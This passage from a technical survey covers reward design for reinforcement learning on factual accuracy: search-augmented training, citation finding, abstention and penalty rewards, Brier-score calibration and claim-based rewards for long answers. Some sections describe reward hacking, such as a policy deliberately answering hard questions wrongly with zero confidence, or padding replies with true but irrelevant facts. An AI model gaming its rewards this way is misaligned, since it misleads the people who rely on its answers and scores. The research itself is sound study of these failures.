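$$\nabla_\theta \log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{policy's tokens}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

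The policy still reads the passages, since they are part of the context y₍<t₎ for everything it writes afterwards. But if the loss included them as outputs, a successful rollout would train the policy to write Wikipedia passages, and a failed one would train it not to write them, however useful they were. *R-Search* (2025) describes the result as gradient noise and a mismatch with the intended objective. *R1-Searcher* (2025) also masks the documents, because the model is not meant to generate them.

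Jin and colleagues tested this with the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on seven question-answering benchmarks. On average, 43.1% of answers were exact matches with the mask and 34.3% without it. The size of that gap is uncertain, because changing the training algorithm moved the average nearly as much. The main runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a second network's prediction of the reward as the baseline. With GRPO, the same model averaged 35.0%, although GRPO did slightly better than PPO on the instruction-tuned version.

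Masking may help for a second reason. In *SSRL* (2025), the model writes its own "search results" from memory, and masking them still improved performance. The derivation above can't explain this, since the policy did choose those tokens. Perhaps long passages take up too much of each update without masking.

Search and training both contributed to the gains in *Search-R1*. The 7B model averaged 18.1% with neither, 27.6% with reinforcement learning alone, 30.4% with retrieved passages but no reinforcement learning, and 43.1% with both search and reinforcement learning. The reward had no term for searching, but the policy searched more often as training went on, presumably because rollouts that included searches were more often right. Smaller models didn't always learn to search well. On Bamboogle, a set of multi-step questions, the 3B base model scored 8.8% after training with search and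 22.4% after training without it.

### Training a model to find citations

*ATTRICITE* uses the same kind of binary outcome reward to train a model to find citations. The model, Qwen3-4B, gets a passage from a computer-science paper with one citation removed. It looks for the missing paper in Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, using tools from the earlier *CiteGuard* system (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The model can take at most five actions, and with each it can search titles and abstracts, search the text of papers, read a paper, or select one it has found. The software hides the paper the passage came from, because its bibliography would reveal the answer.

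Choi and colleagues trained on 350 passages from 2024 publications and tested on 299 from 2025. None of the papers the model had to find in the test were in the 2024 pool, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing papers during this training. Each step used two passages with eight rollouts each. The checkpoint that did best on 60 validation passages came at step 475, after 7,600 rollouts and about 26 GPU-hours, which is very little for this kind of training.

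| System | Target found by search | Target selected once found | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed query, top result | 35.5% | – | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 58.6% | 84.2% | 49.4% |
| *ATTRICITE* | 68.1% | 87.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.9% | 89.8% | 63.7% |

The gain of 10.4 points has a 95% interval of 6.4 to 14.5. Roughly four-fifths of it comes from better searching, if we split the gain by the logarithms of the two factors. In one test passage, a "single direction" inside a model controls whether it refuses harmful requests. The untrained model ended up searching for the psychology and neuroscience of decision making and never found the paper. The trained model kept the passage's distinctive words in its query and found the paper immediately.

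Training on computer science passages also raised accuracy on 143 biomedical passages, from 42.9% to 54.1%. But Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without this training, scored 72.0% on the main test, higher than *ATTRICITE*. The experiment has no supervised baseline trained on successful searches, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary.

Searching was also easier in this test than it would be in practice. Choi and colleagues kept a passage only if a simple query made from its own words returned the target among the top 20 results, so the data probably contain few passages that describe a paper in quite different words from its title and abstract. Even with this filter, the trained model's searches missed the target 32% of the time, and better selection among the search results cannot recover a target that the search missed.

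Some of the citations counted as errors are reasonable. Reviewers who examined 100 of the original test passages found a plausible alternative to the author's citation for 15 of them. In *CiteGuard*, people doing a similar task chose the author's paper 69.2% of the time. Kimi-K2, one of the models tested there, chose it 59.7% of the time, but its score rose to 71.6% when papers that annotators accepted as relevant also counted. *ATTRICITE* gives such alternatives no reward, so GRPO makes them less likely whenever another rollout in the group succeeds.

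### A bonus for finding the right paper

Most failures happen in the search, so one idea is to reward the model for finding the target even if it then selects something else. Choi and colleagues tried this in an appendix, keeping the reward of one for a correct selection and adding 0.1 if the target appeared in any search result.

| Training passages | Reward | Target found by search | Target selected once found | Correct overall |
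|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | Outcome only | 68.1% | 87.7% | 59.8% |
| 350 | With bonus | 62.5% | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 | Outcome only | 68.7% | 85.9% | 59.0% |
| 1,000 | With bonus | 67.2% | 86.7% | 58.3% |

The bonus lowered accuracy by 7.8 points with 350 passages (95% interval 3.5 to 12.2). With 1,000 passages, the difference was 0.7 points and could easily be chance.

GRPO's normalization may explain part of the harm. Suppose one of eight rollouts finds the target but selects another paper, while the other seven don't find it. Normalization removes the scale of the rewards, so the 0.1 bonus for finding the target gives this rollout the same +2.65 advantage as a lone correct answer. Training then reinforces its bad selection along with its good search. This fits the drop in selection accuracy, but it doesn't explain why the bonus left the model worse at finding the target.

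An unlucky training run could explain both results, because each row of the table seems to rest on a single run and the intervals cover only differences between test passages. Choi and colleagues tried only one size of bonus and call the comparison exploratory. The comparison gives designers no reason to add such a bonus, but it is too small to rule out that a different bonus would help. Rewarding individual search turns is a more detailed version of the same idea.

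### Choosing among documents

A designer can also leave the searching to a separate system and train the model only to use what it returns. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-RL*, did this with questions whose answers require combining two to four documents. The model receives these "gold" documents mixed with irrelevant ones, called distractors, and has to answer and cite the documents it used. The reward adds up three parts:

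- The answer earns 5 points if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise.
- Citations earn 5 points times the share of gold documents cited, minus 2 for each wrong citation.
- Formatting earns a bonus if it is correct, and a penalty otherwise.

The citation part of the reward determines how sure the model should be before it adds a citation. With two gold documents, a right citation adds 2.5 points and a wrong one subtracts 2, so adding a citation raises the expected reward if its probability of being right is above 2/4.5, or 44%. With four gold documents, a right citation adds only 1.25 points, and the threshold rises to 62%. The reward therefore encourages more caution on questions that need more sources, which is probably not what a designer would want.

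Changing the number of distractors is a convenient way to set the pass rate. A random pair of documents is right one time in three if two of three documents are gold, and one time in 190 if two of 20 are. If the reward required exactly the right pair, 94% of groups of seven (the size Huang and colleagues used) would contain both right and wrong choices in the first case, and 4% in the second. Their reward gives partial credit and their model doesn't choose at random, so the real difference is smaller, but in the same direction.

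The training sets compared here each had 5,000 questions and differed only in the number of distractors. The trained models were then tested with many distractors. The scores below, out of 100, combine answer and citation accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Training set | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.6 | 25.6 | 44.0 |
| All questions with the most distractors | 69.8 | 46.2 | 72.3 |
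| Distractors increase step by step | 73.3 | 51.1 | 75.4 |
| Half with the fewest, half with the most | 74.7 | 54.5 | 73.5 |

Both training sets with easy questions produced better results than the one without, even though the test was hard. Citation rewards also rose much faster early in training when the model started with few distractors. The benefit apparently comes from including easy questions rather than from presenting them first, since the MuSiQue score stayed at 51.1 when Huang and colleagues shuffled the step-by-step set at random.

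However, much of the improvement did not come from choosing documents. With the formatting reward alone, the half-and-half set raised the MuSiQue score from 25.6 to 41.8, more than half of the full gain. A designer should run this control, which takes few resources, before crediting a citation reward with an improvement.

The main limitation is that the gold documents were always present, so the model never had to detect missing evidence. A real search engine would often fail to return the evidence, and Huang and colleagues suggest training the model to answer "unanswerable" in such cases.

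A policy can also retrieve the right document and fail to use it. Even after training, the *ATTRICITE* model selected another paper in 12% of the cases where its searches had found the target. This failure would be harder to detect in *Search-R1*, because an answer from memory earns the same reward as one from the passages. A policy that can already answer from memory therefore gains no reward by using the passages. Only a reward for whether a passage supports the claim would distinguish the two kinds of answer.

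### Whether training improves recall without documents

Training with documents teaches a model to search and select, and there is little reason to expect it to improve recall without them. The mask makes improvement even less likely, because the loss never trains the policy to produce the facts in the retrieved passages. But reinforcement learning can train recall directly, and three recent papers find that this works within limits.

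Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained models to answer short factual questions immediately, with no reasoning and a binary reward. They removed test questions that asked about a fact in the training set, so the model could not gain by memorizing answers. These are the percentages of correct answers on Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches, and on SimpleQA, a much harder set:

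| Model | Natural Questions, before | After | SimpleQA, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 46.4 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8 | 36.9 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 34.1 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

The gains on Natural Questions are large for a model that has learned no new facts about the test questions. Yang and colleagues explain them by sampling repeated answers to each question before and after training. After training, one or two samples included a right answer about as often as 16 or 32 did before, but with 256 samples the gap between the trained and untrained models was substantially smaller. The untrained model could therefore already produce most of the right answers, but with low probability, and training made them the most likely. On SimpleQA, the models rarely produced right answers, so training had little to reinforce.

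The gains also depended on the grader, a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with exact matching, the gains on Natural Questions fell from 13–16 points to 1–4. They attribute the drop to sparse rewards, since exact matching rejects many correct answers that are worded differently.

Exact matching can also make an improvement look larger than it is. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model on trivia questions and let it reason before answering. Its exact-match score on new trivia questions rose by 27 points, but the gain was only 10 points when they extracted the model's answer and checked whether it contained the reference, so most of the 27 points came from changes in wording. By the looser measure, the model gained 4.2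 points on Natural Questions and 0.6 on SimpleQA, too little to distinguish from chance.

In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate better access to existing knowledge from new knowledge. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on obscure facts it had probably never seen, then tested it on well-documented facts of other kinds that it had failed to recall in three attempts. Accuracy rose from 0% to 10.1%, compared with 1.0% for supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The zero baseline slightly exaggerates the gain, because a model that fails a question three times may still succeed on the fourth. But the supervised model had the same chance and reached only 1.0%, so luck probably explains very little of the 10.1%.

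This is encouraging for short answers, but probably less so for references. All three papers test recall of short answers, such as names and dates, but a reference is a long string that has to be right in several places. If its pass rate is around one in 10,000, recalling a reference is at least as hard as answering the SimpleQA questions, and retrieval is the better option.

Training can also benefit from questions that the model almost never answers correctly. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each training question before training. Questions with no right answer among the 128 made up about 18% of the data, yet training on them alone gave 83% of the gain from training on all the data. Training on an equal number of questions that the model usually got right gave 31%. The model may still have been able to answer the hard questions occasionally, since zero successes in 128 tries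 are compatible with a pass rate of up to 2.3%. The reward on these questions rose slowly during training, as rare successes appeared and GRPO reinforced them.

Huang and colleagues found the opposite with documents. Training on questions that the model had failed eight times gave somewhat lower scores than training on questions it could answer. They suggest this is because more groups had identical rewards. They went through their data only once, with seven rollouts per question, so a rare success was unlikely to appear and even less likely to recur. If that explains the lower scores, hard questions are worth including only when training can return to them many times.

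## Scoring short answers: correct, wrong and "I don't know"

Search raises the pass rate, but the policy still fails some questions. When it has neither retrieved nor recalled the answer, it can guess or abstain by outputting "I don't know". If the reward is one for a correct answer and zero for everything else, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining.

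### Why guessing pays

If the policy's best answer to the hip question is right with probability p, answering scores p on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under such a grader, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. This is because every question has some response that scores one, so at least one answer always has an expected score above zero.

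Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why hallucinations survive training. Pre-training leaves errors on facts that rarely appear in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, for example, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could turn these errors into abstentions, but developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), makes the same argument. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search fails.

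The proof identifies the behavior that scores highest. It doesn't establish that training will find it, which takes an experiment.

### How accuracy-only training removes refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Across the four models and three test sets, refusal rates after training were at most 16%, and most were close to zero.

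To fix this, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a number that the solution needs. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, although it had trained only on mathematics. However, its score fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and from 57% to 50% on harder competition problems. The smallest model hardly changed with 10% unanswerable problems and needed 30%.

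The share of unanswerable problems affects whether refusing earns more than answering, even when the reward rule stays the same. Suppose a share u of the problems is unanswerable, and the policy can't tell which ones but solves the others with probability p. Refusing earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p, so refusing is better when p is below u/(1 − u). That cutoff is 0.11 when 10% of the problems are unanswerable and 0.43 at 30%. At 50%, refusing everything is at least as good as answering. This fits the results for Qwen2.5-7B, whose average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% with no unanswerable problems to 45% when they made up half the data.

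The 99% figure needs some caution because Shi and colleagues tested no answerable factual questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored just as well. Their reward also gives zero for abstaining on a solvable problem, however hard. The hip question has an answer, so a policy that recognizes this would still maximize its expected reward by guessing.

### Charging for wrong answers

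A designer can make abstention worthwhile on answerable questions by subtracting L points for a wrong answer, while a right answer still earns one point and an abstention zero. Answering then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A question that the policy gets right 30% of the time shows the effect:

| Penalty L | Confidence needed to answer | Average reward for answering at p = 0.3 | Better choice |
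|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | Answer |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.125 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | Abstain |
| 2 | 67% | −1.10 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues instead choose a confidence threshold t first, then set the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t), so that answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when confidence is above t. (Their paper pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) They propose stating the threshold in the question, because the right level of caution depends on the penalty.

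Under GRPO, penalizing wrong answers is equivalent to rewarding abstentions. After normalization, rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer produce the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Only the relative position of the abstention reward between the other two matters. If a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores 1, the reward for abstaining equals the confidence threshold for answering.

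Suppose a group of eight rollouts on the hip question contains two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know", so that about 30% of the attempted answers are right. The advantages are:

| Rewards for right, "I don't know", wrong | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 1.60 | 0.44 | −0.73 |
| 1, 0, −2 | 1.51 | 0.76 | −0.76 |

A binary reward gives abstentions the same score as wrong answers, so training discourages both equally. If correct answers score 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1, GRPO reinforces abstentions in any group where wrong answers outnumber correct ones. It can only do this if some rollouts abstain, so the prompt should offer "I don't know" as an answer.

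Right answers still get the largest advantage in every row. If a question recurs many times in training, the right answer can become the policy's most likely response, and always giving it earns more reward than abstaining. The threshold matters most for questions the policy hasn't trained on, where it has to estimate from the question and any documents it has found whether its answer is likely to be right.

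### The ternary reward in TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested the version with a penalty of one, which they call a ternary reward because it has three values. They trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. A language model judged whether the answers matched the reference. The baselines included:

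- Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers.
- R-Tuning, which first samples 256 answers to each question. If none is right, it replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" for supervised fine-tuning.
- RLKF, an earlier reinforcement learning method for teaching models to refuse unknown questions.
- GRPO with a binary reward that scores abstentions as wrong.

These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over the four test sets, in percent. Whatever is neither right nor wrong is an abstention.

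| Method | Right, no retrieval | Wrong, no retrieval | Right, with retrieval | Wrong, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.1 | 53.1 | 37.7 | 54.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.8 | 75.2 | 41.1 | 58.9 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| RLKF | 24.9 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 35.4 |
| Binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| Ternary reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 |

The binary reward produced the most right answers and almost no abstentions, with or without retrieval, which supports the claim that retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess. With retrieval, the ternary model gave 7.8 points fewer right answers than the binary one and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones. If the two models otherwise answered alike, about 21% of the answers the ternary model withheld would have been right. That is well below the 50% threshold, so most of the abstentions seem justified.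 The same calculation without retrieval gives 12%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, with right answers at 1 and wrong ones at −1. In this setup, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG with retrieval, the results moved as the thresholds predict:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
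| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

They conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining is best, because it gives the highest share of right answers minus wrong ones. But that measure also counts an abstention as zero, so it favors a reward of zero. If an abstention were worth half a point, the third row would come out ahead, at 51.6 against 49.2. The reward for abstaining should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does, which can't be determined from a benchmark. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination, and that moderate values reduce larger models' accuracy only slightly.

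Marking unknown questions in advance did not help the ternary reward. Wei and colleagues used the 256 samples to find questions that the model never got right, and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. The average of right minus wrong answers fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model improved. The labels may also have blocked learning. In the recall experiments by Yang and colleagues, most of the benefit of training came from questions that the model had failed 128 times, and rewarding only abstention on such questions would remove that benefit.

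### When the policy abstains too much

Training a model to abstain on one kind of question can make it abstain on others that it could answer. Before R-Tuning on CRAG, the Llama model got 83% of GSM8K problems right. Afterward, it abstained on 91% of them and got 2% right. The model trained with the ternary reward abstained on 3% and got 85% right, so learning to abstain doesn't always have such a large effect on other questions.

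A strict grader can cause the same collapse under a ternary reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with simple rules, the trained model answered 3.6% of the CRAG questions wrongly and almost none correctly, and abstained on the rest. This was probably because the rules rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and the grader accepts 60% of its right answers. Only 48% of its answers then pass, so with a penalty of one for each answer marked wrong, the model gets a higher reward by abstaining on everything. Under a purely binary reward, the same grader would slow learning but give the model no reason to stop answering.

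GRPO has trouble reversing a collapse into constant abstention, because a group in which every rollout abstains gives no signal. A policy that abstains 99% of the time on a question produces at least one answer in only 8% of its groups, even if it would nearly always be right when it answered. The risk of collapse grows with the reward for abstaining. On short questions, Chen and colleagues reward abstaining as much as a right answer, so they rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy from abstaining on everything.

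### More signal, but no new facts

Rewarding abstention seems to remedy sparse rewards. If the policy answers a question correctly once in 1,000 tries, fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses contain a correct answer. If it abstains 20% of the time and an abstention scores higher than a wrong answer, about 83% of groups contain responses with different rewards.

Nearly all of this signal concerns whether to answer. "I don't know" earns the same reward whether the right answer is two days or two weeks, so reinforcing it can't teach the policy which one is right. Reinforcing it also makes the right answer rarer, from once in 1,000 rollouts to once in 100,000 when the policy abstains 99% of the time.

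In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for an answer in an invalid format. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing when the model's confidence is above 10%. The training set included trivia and mathematics problems, some of them unanswerable, as well as questions that call for long answers. Training made Qwen3-4B much more cautious but did not add to its knowledge. On SimpleQA, its share of wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, and its share of right answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%.

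On TriviaQA, where the model knew more of the answers at the start, the share of right answers did rise, from 33.7% to 45.4%. In another model, MiMo-7B, the rate of wrong answers on TriviaQA dropped steeply in the first 40 steps with little change in accuracy, which began to climb only after that. The model probably learned to abstain first because the same phrase works for every question, whereas each right answer is different. A designer who logs only the hallucination rate could mistake the early drop for better knowledge, so right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are worth logging separately.

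### Scoring a stated confidence

A ternary reward fixes one confidence threshold for answering during training. Alternatively, the policy can answer every question and give the probability that its answer is correct, so that users can apply their own thresholds. The reward must then be a proper scoring rule, which means that the policy maximizes its expected reward by giving its actual estimate.

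Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome (one for right, zero for wrong). Their reward is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier score. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

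$$p - \left[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\,\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the policy should state its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², which grows with p, so it should also give the answer most likely to be right. At p = 0.3, a policy that states 30% confidence earns 0.09 on average, and one that states 90% earns −0.27.

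Keeping the correctness point in the reward is essential. Without it, the policy could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state zero confidence, and earn a perfect Brier score of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They show that the reward is safe only if the weight on the Brier score is at most one. These are the average rewards for an honest attempt, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero under all four rules:

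| Reward | Honest attempt, p = 0.3 | Honest attempt, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier score | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Minus Brier score only | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.31 | 0.57 |

With the double weight, the policy would try to answer easy questions correctly and deliberately answer hard ones wrong. Damani and colleagues found no clear evidence of this behavior in their experiments, but Tan and colleagues report that it occurs on practical datasets under rewards that allow it.

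The logarithmic score in the last row gives log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is also proper, but the penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, so one point for correctness can't always make up for it. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward more safely by training the model to state its confidence in an answer it has already given, so the confidence can't influence which answer the model picks.

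The Brier reward and the confidence threshold turn out to be closely related. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the penalty of Kalai and colleagues over many thresholds, with any nonnegative weights for which the average exists, gives a reward under which honesty is optimal. To get the Brier case, multiply the ternary reward for threshold t by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t. Then draw t at random between zero and one, and count the answer only if the stated confidence q is above t. The average reward for a right answer is

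$$\int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1-(1-q)^2\right]$$

and for a wrong one it is −q²/2. These are exactly half the rewards that Damani and colleagues use. Their method therefore trains the policy for every threshold at once.

They tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two documents, after removing some of the needed documents to create real uncertainty. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The table shows accuracy and calibration error on standard HotpotQA and six other datasets.

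| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model is a somewhat weak baseline because it was never trained to state a confidence. A stronger baseline used a second model, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, so much of the gain is available without changing the reward, though this requires running two models.

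*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* trains a model to give calibrated probabilities that its answers are correct and to abstain when they fall below a threshold the user sets. How well such a threshold works depends on the calibration error for the user's questions. With an average error of 0.21, as on the other datasets above, answers with a stated confidence of 80% might be right only about 60% of the time.

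## Scoring long answers: all-or-nothing or share of correct claims

A longer reply to the hip question might recommend surgery within two days and then discuss the risks of waiting, the choice of anaesthetic and the time to recovery. Some of its claims can be true and others false, and no reference answer covers them all. The grader has to check the claims against evidence and combine the verdicts into one reward.

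The usual pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model splits the reply into claims that can each stand alone, replacing "it" or "they" with a name.
2. A search engine or retriever finds passages about each claim.
3. A language model reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim.
4. The grader divides the number of supported claims, S, by the total number of claims, T.

VeriScore is a pipeline of this kind, widely used both to test models and as a reward. How the first step extracts claims can matter a lot. For example, Chen, Asai and colleagues instruct their extractor to skip suggestions and advice, so "operate within two days" might not count as a claim, although "guidelines recommend surgery within two days" would.

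An all-or-nothing reward gives one point to a reply with no errors and zero to any other. Suppose a reply makes nine true claims and one false one. The table compares its scores with those of some easy alternatives. The smoothed share adds one to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when a reply contains no claims.

| Reply | Share, S/T | Smoothed share, S/(T+1) | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
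| Nine true claims, one false | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0 |
| False claim removed | 1.000 | 0.900 | 1 |
| False claim kept, ten true remarks about hips added | 0.950 | 0.905 | 0 |
| One true claim and nothing else | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1 |

Under the smoothed share, padding the reply with trivia pays slightly more than removing the error. Padding also raises the plain share. If a new claim is true with probability p, the expected share becomes (S + p)/(T + 1), which is higher than before whenever

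$$p > \frac{S}{T}$$

So if half of a reply's claims are false, adding any claim that is more likely true than false raises its expected score, and safe generalities raise it most. Under the all-or-nothing reward, an extra claim can only lower the chance of passing. This removes the incentive to pad, but also the incentive to give useful detail. As the last row shows, a reply with a single true claim earns full marks.

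### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a plain factuality score is prone to reward hacking. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Nearly all its claims were true, but most didn't answer the question.

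Their reward has three terms:

$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu \, \mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the reply}]$$

The reward has three parts. The first measures precision, the share of claims that are correct. The second rewards detail, with diminishing returns. For the third, the starting model writes its own answer to the question and then judges whether that answer or the trained model's is better. Output in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

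The weight λ sets how many false claims a reply can add along with extra true ones without lowering its reward. If one reply has ten true claims and no false ones, a longer reply with twenty true claims and one false claim earns the same reward when λ is zero. When λ is 0.1, the longer reply earns more even with two false claims.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. They first used supervised fine-tuning on the model's own replies, taking the most precise of ten for each prompt. They then used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 prompts, with four rollouts each. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per reply, so they ran its steps in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds. The grader still used 32 GPUs, compared with 40 for training and generating rollouts.

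These are averages over six test sets. GPT-4o judged how often each model's reply was better than the starting model's.

| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per reply | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| RL, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| RL, precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
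| RL, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| RL, all three terms (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| RL, all three terms (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Without a relevance term, rewarding detail improved both precision and the number of supported claims but made the replies worse. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant. A designer who tracked only those two measures would have chosen this model. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by 1.6 points.

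Their main model uses λ = 0, so its 23.1-point gain in precision comes from the precision and relevance terms alone. The number of supported claims still rose by 23%, perhaps partly because the smoothed share gives longer replies a higher score when precision is equal.

The comparison with DPO favors reinforcement learning less than DPO's low win rate suggests. DPO reached almost the same precision, and its win rate may be low because its training pairs were chosen by precision without checking relevance. Replies from reinforcement learning on precision alone also lost to the starting model's more than half the time. The experiment supports adding a relevance check, but it doesn't show that DPO with the same check would do worse. It also has no human evaluation, and the test used the same kind of claim pipeline as the reward, although with different models.

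### The all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues call their reward binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). They took training prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Before training, they searched Google with the text of each prompt's existing response, saved up to ten web pages as evidence, and dropped the prompt if they found fewer than three.

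During training, a keyword-based retriever picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages. Qwen3-32B reads them together with the whole reply, and the reply earns the reward only if the model finds no contradiction. This takes one pass and no claim extraction, so grading ran two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

The grader checks whether the documents contradict the answer, which is a weaker test than checking whether they support it. Its instructions are to give full marks to information that the documents don't mention, and not to count omissions as errors. A correct detail missing from the saved pages therefore doesn't lower the score, whereas it would count as a failure if the score were the share of supported claims. But an invented trial of hip surgery would probably pass too, since web pages rarely state that a trial does not exist, so references need a separate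 check.

The main runs trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using 16 prompts per step, eight rollouts per prompt and typically 2,000 steps. The alternatives were supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with either the VeriScore share or a language model's rating of overall quality as the reward. In the table, the long-form hallucination rate is the share of claims that the evidence did not support, averaged over biographies and WildHallucinations (prompts about real-world entities). The short-form rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, averaged over PopQA (trivia) and GPQA (graduate-level science). AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's reply to a baseline reply, adjusted for length.

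| Model and training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval | Average of ten capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| RL, quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
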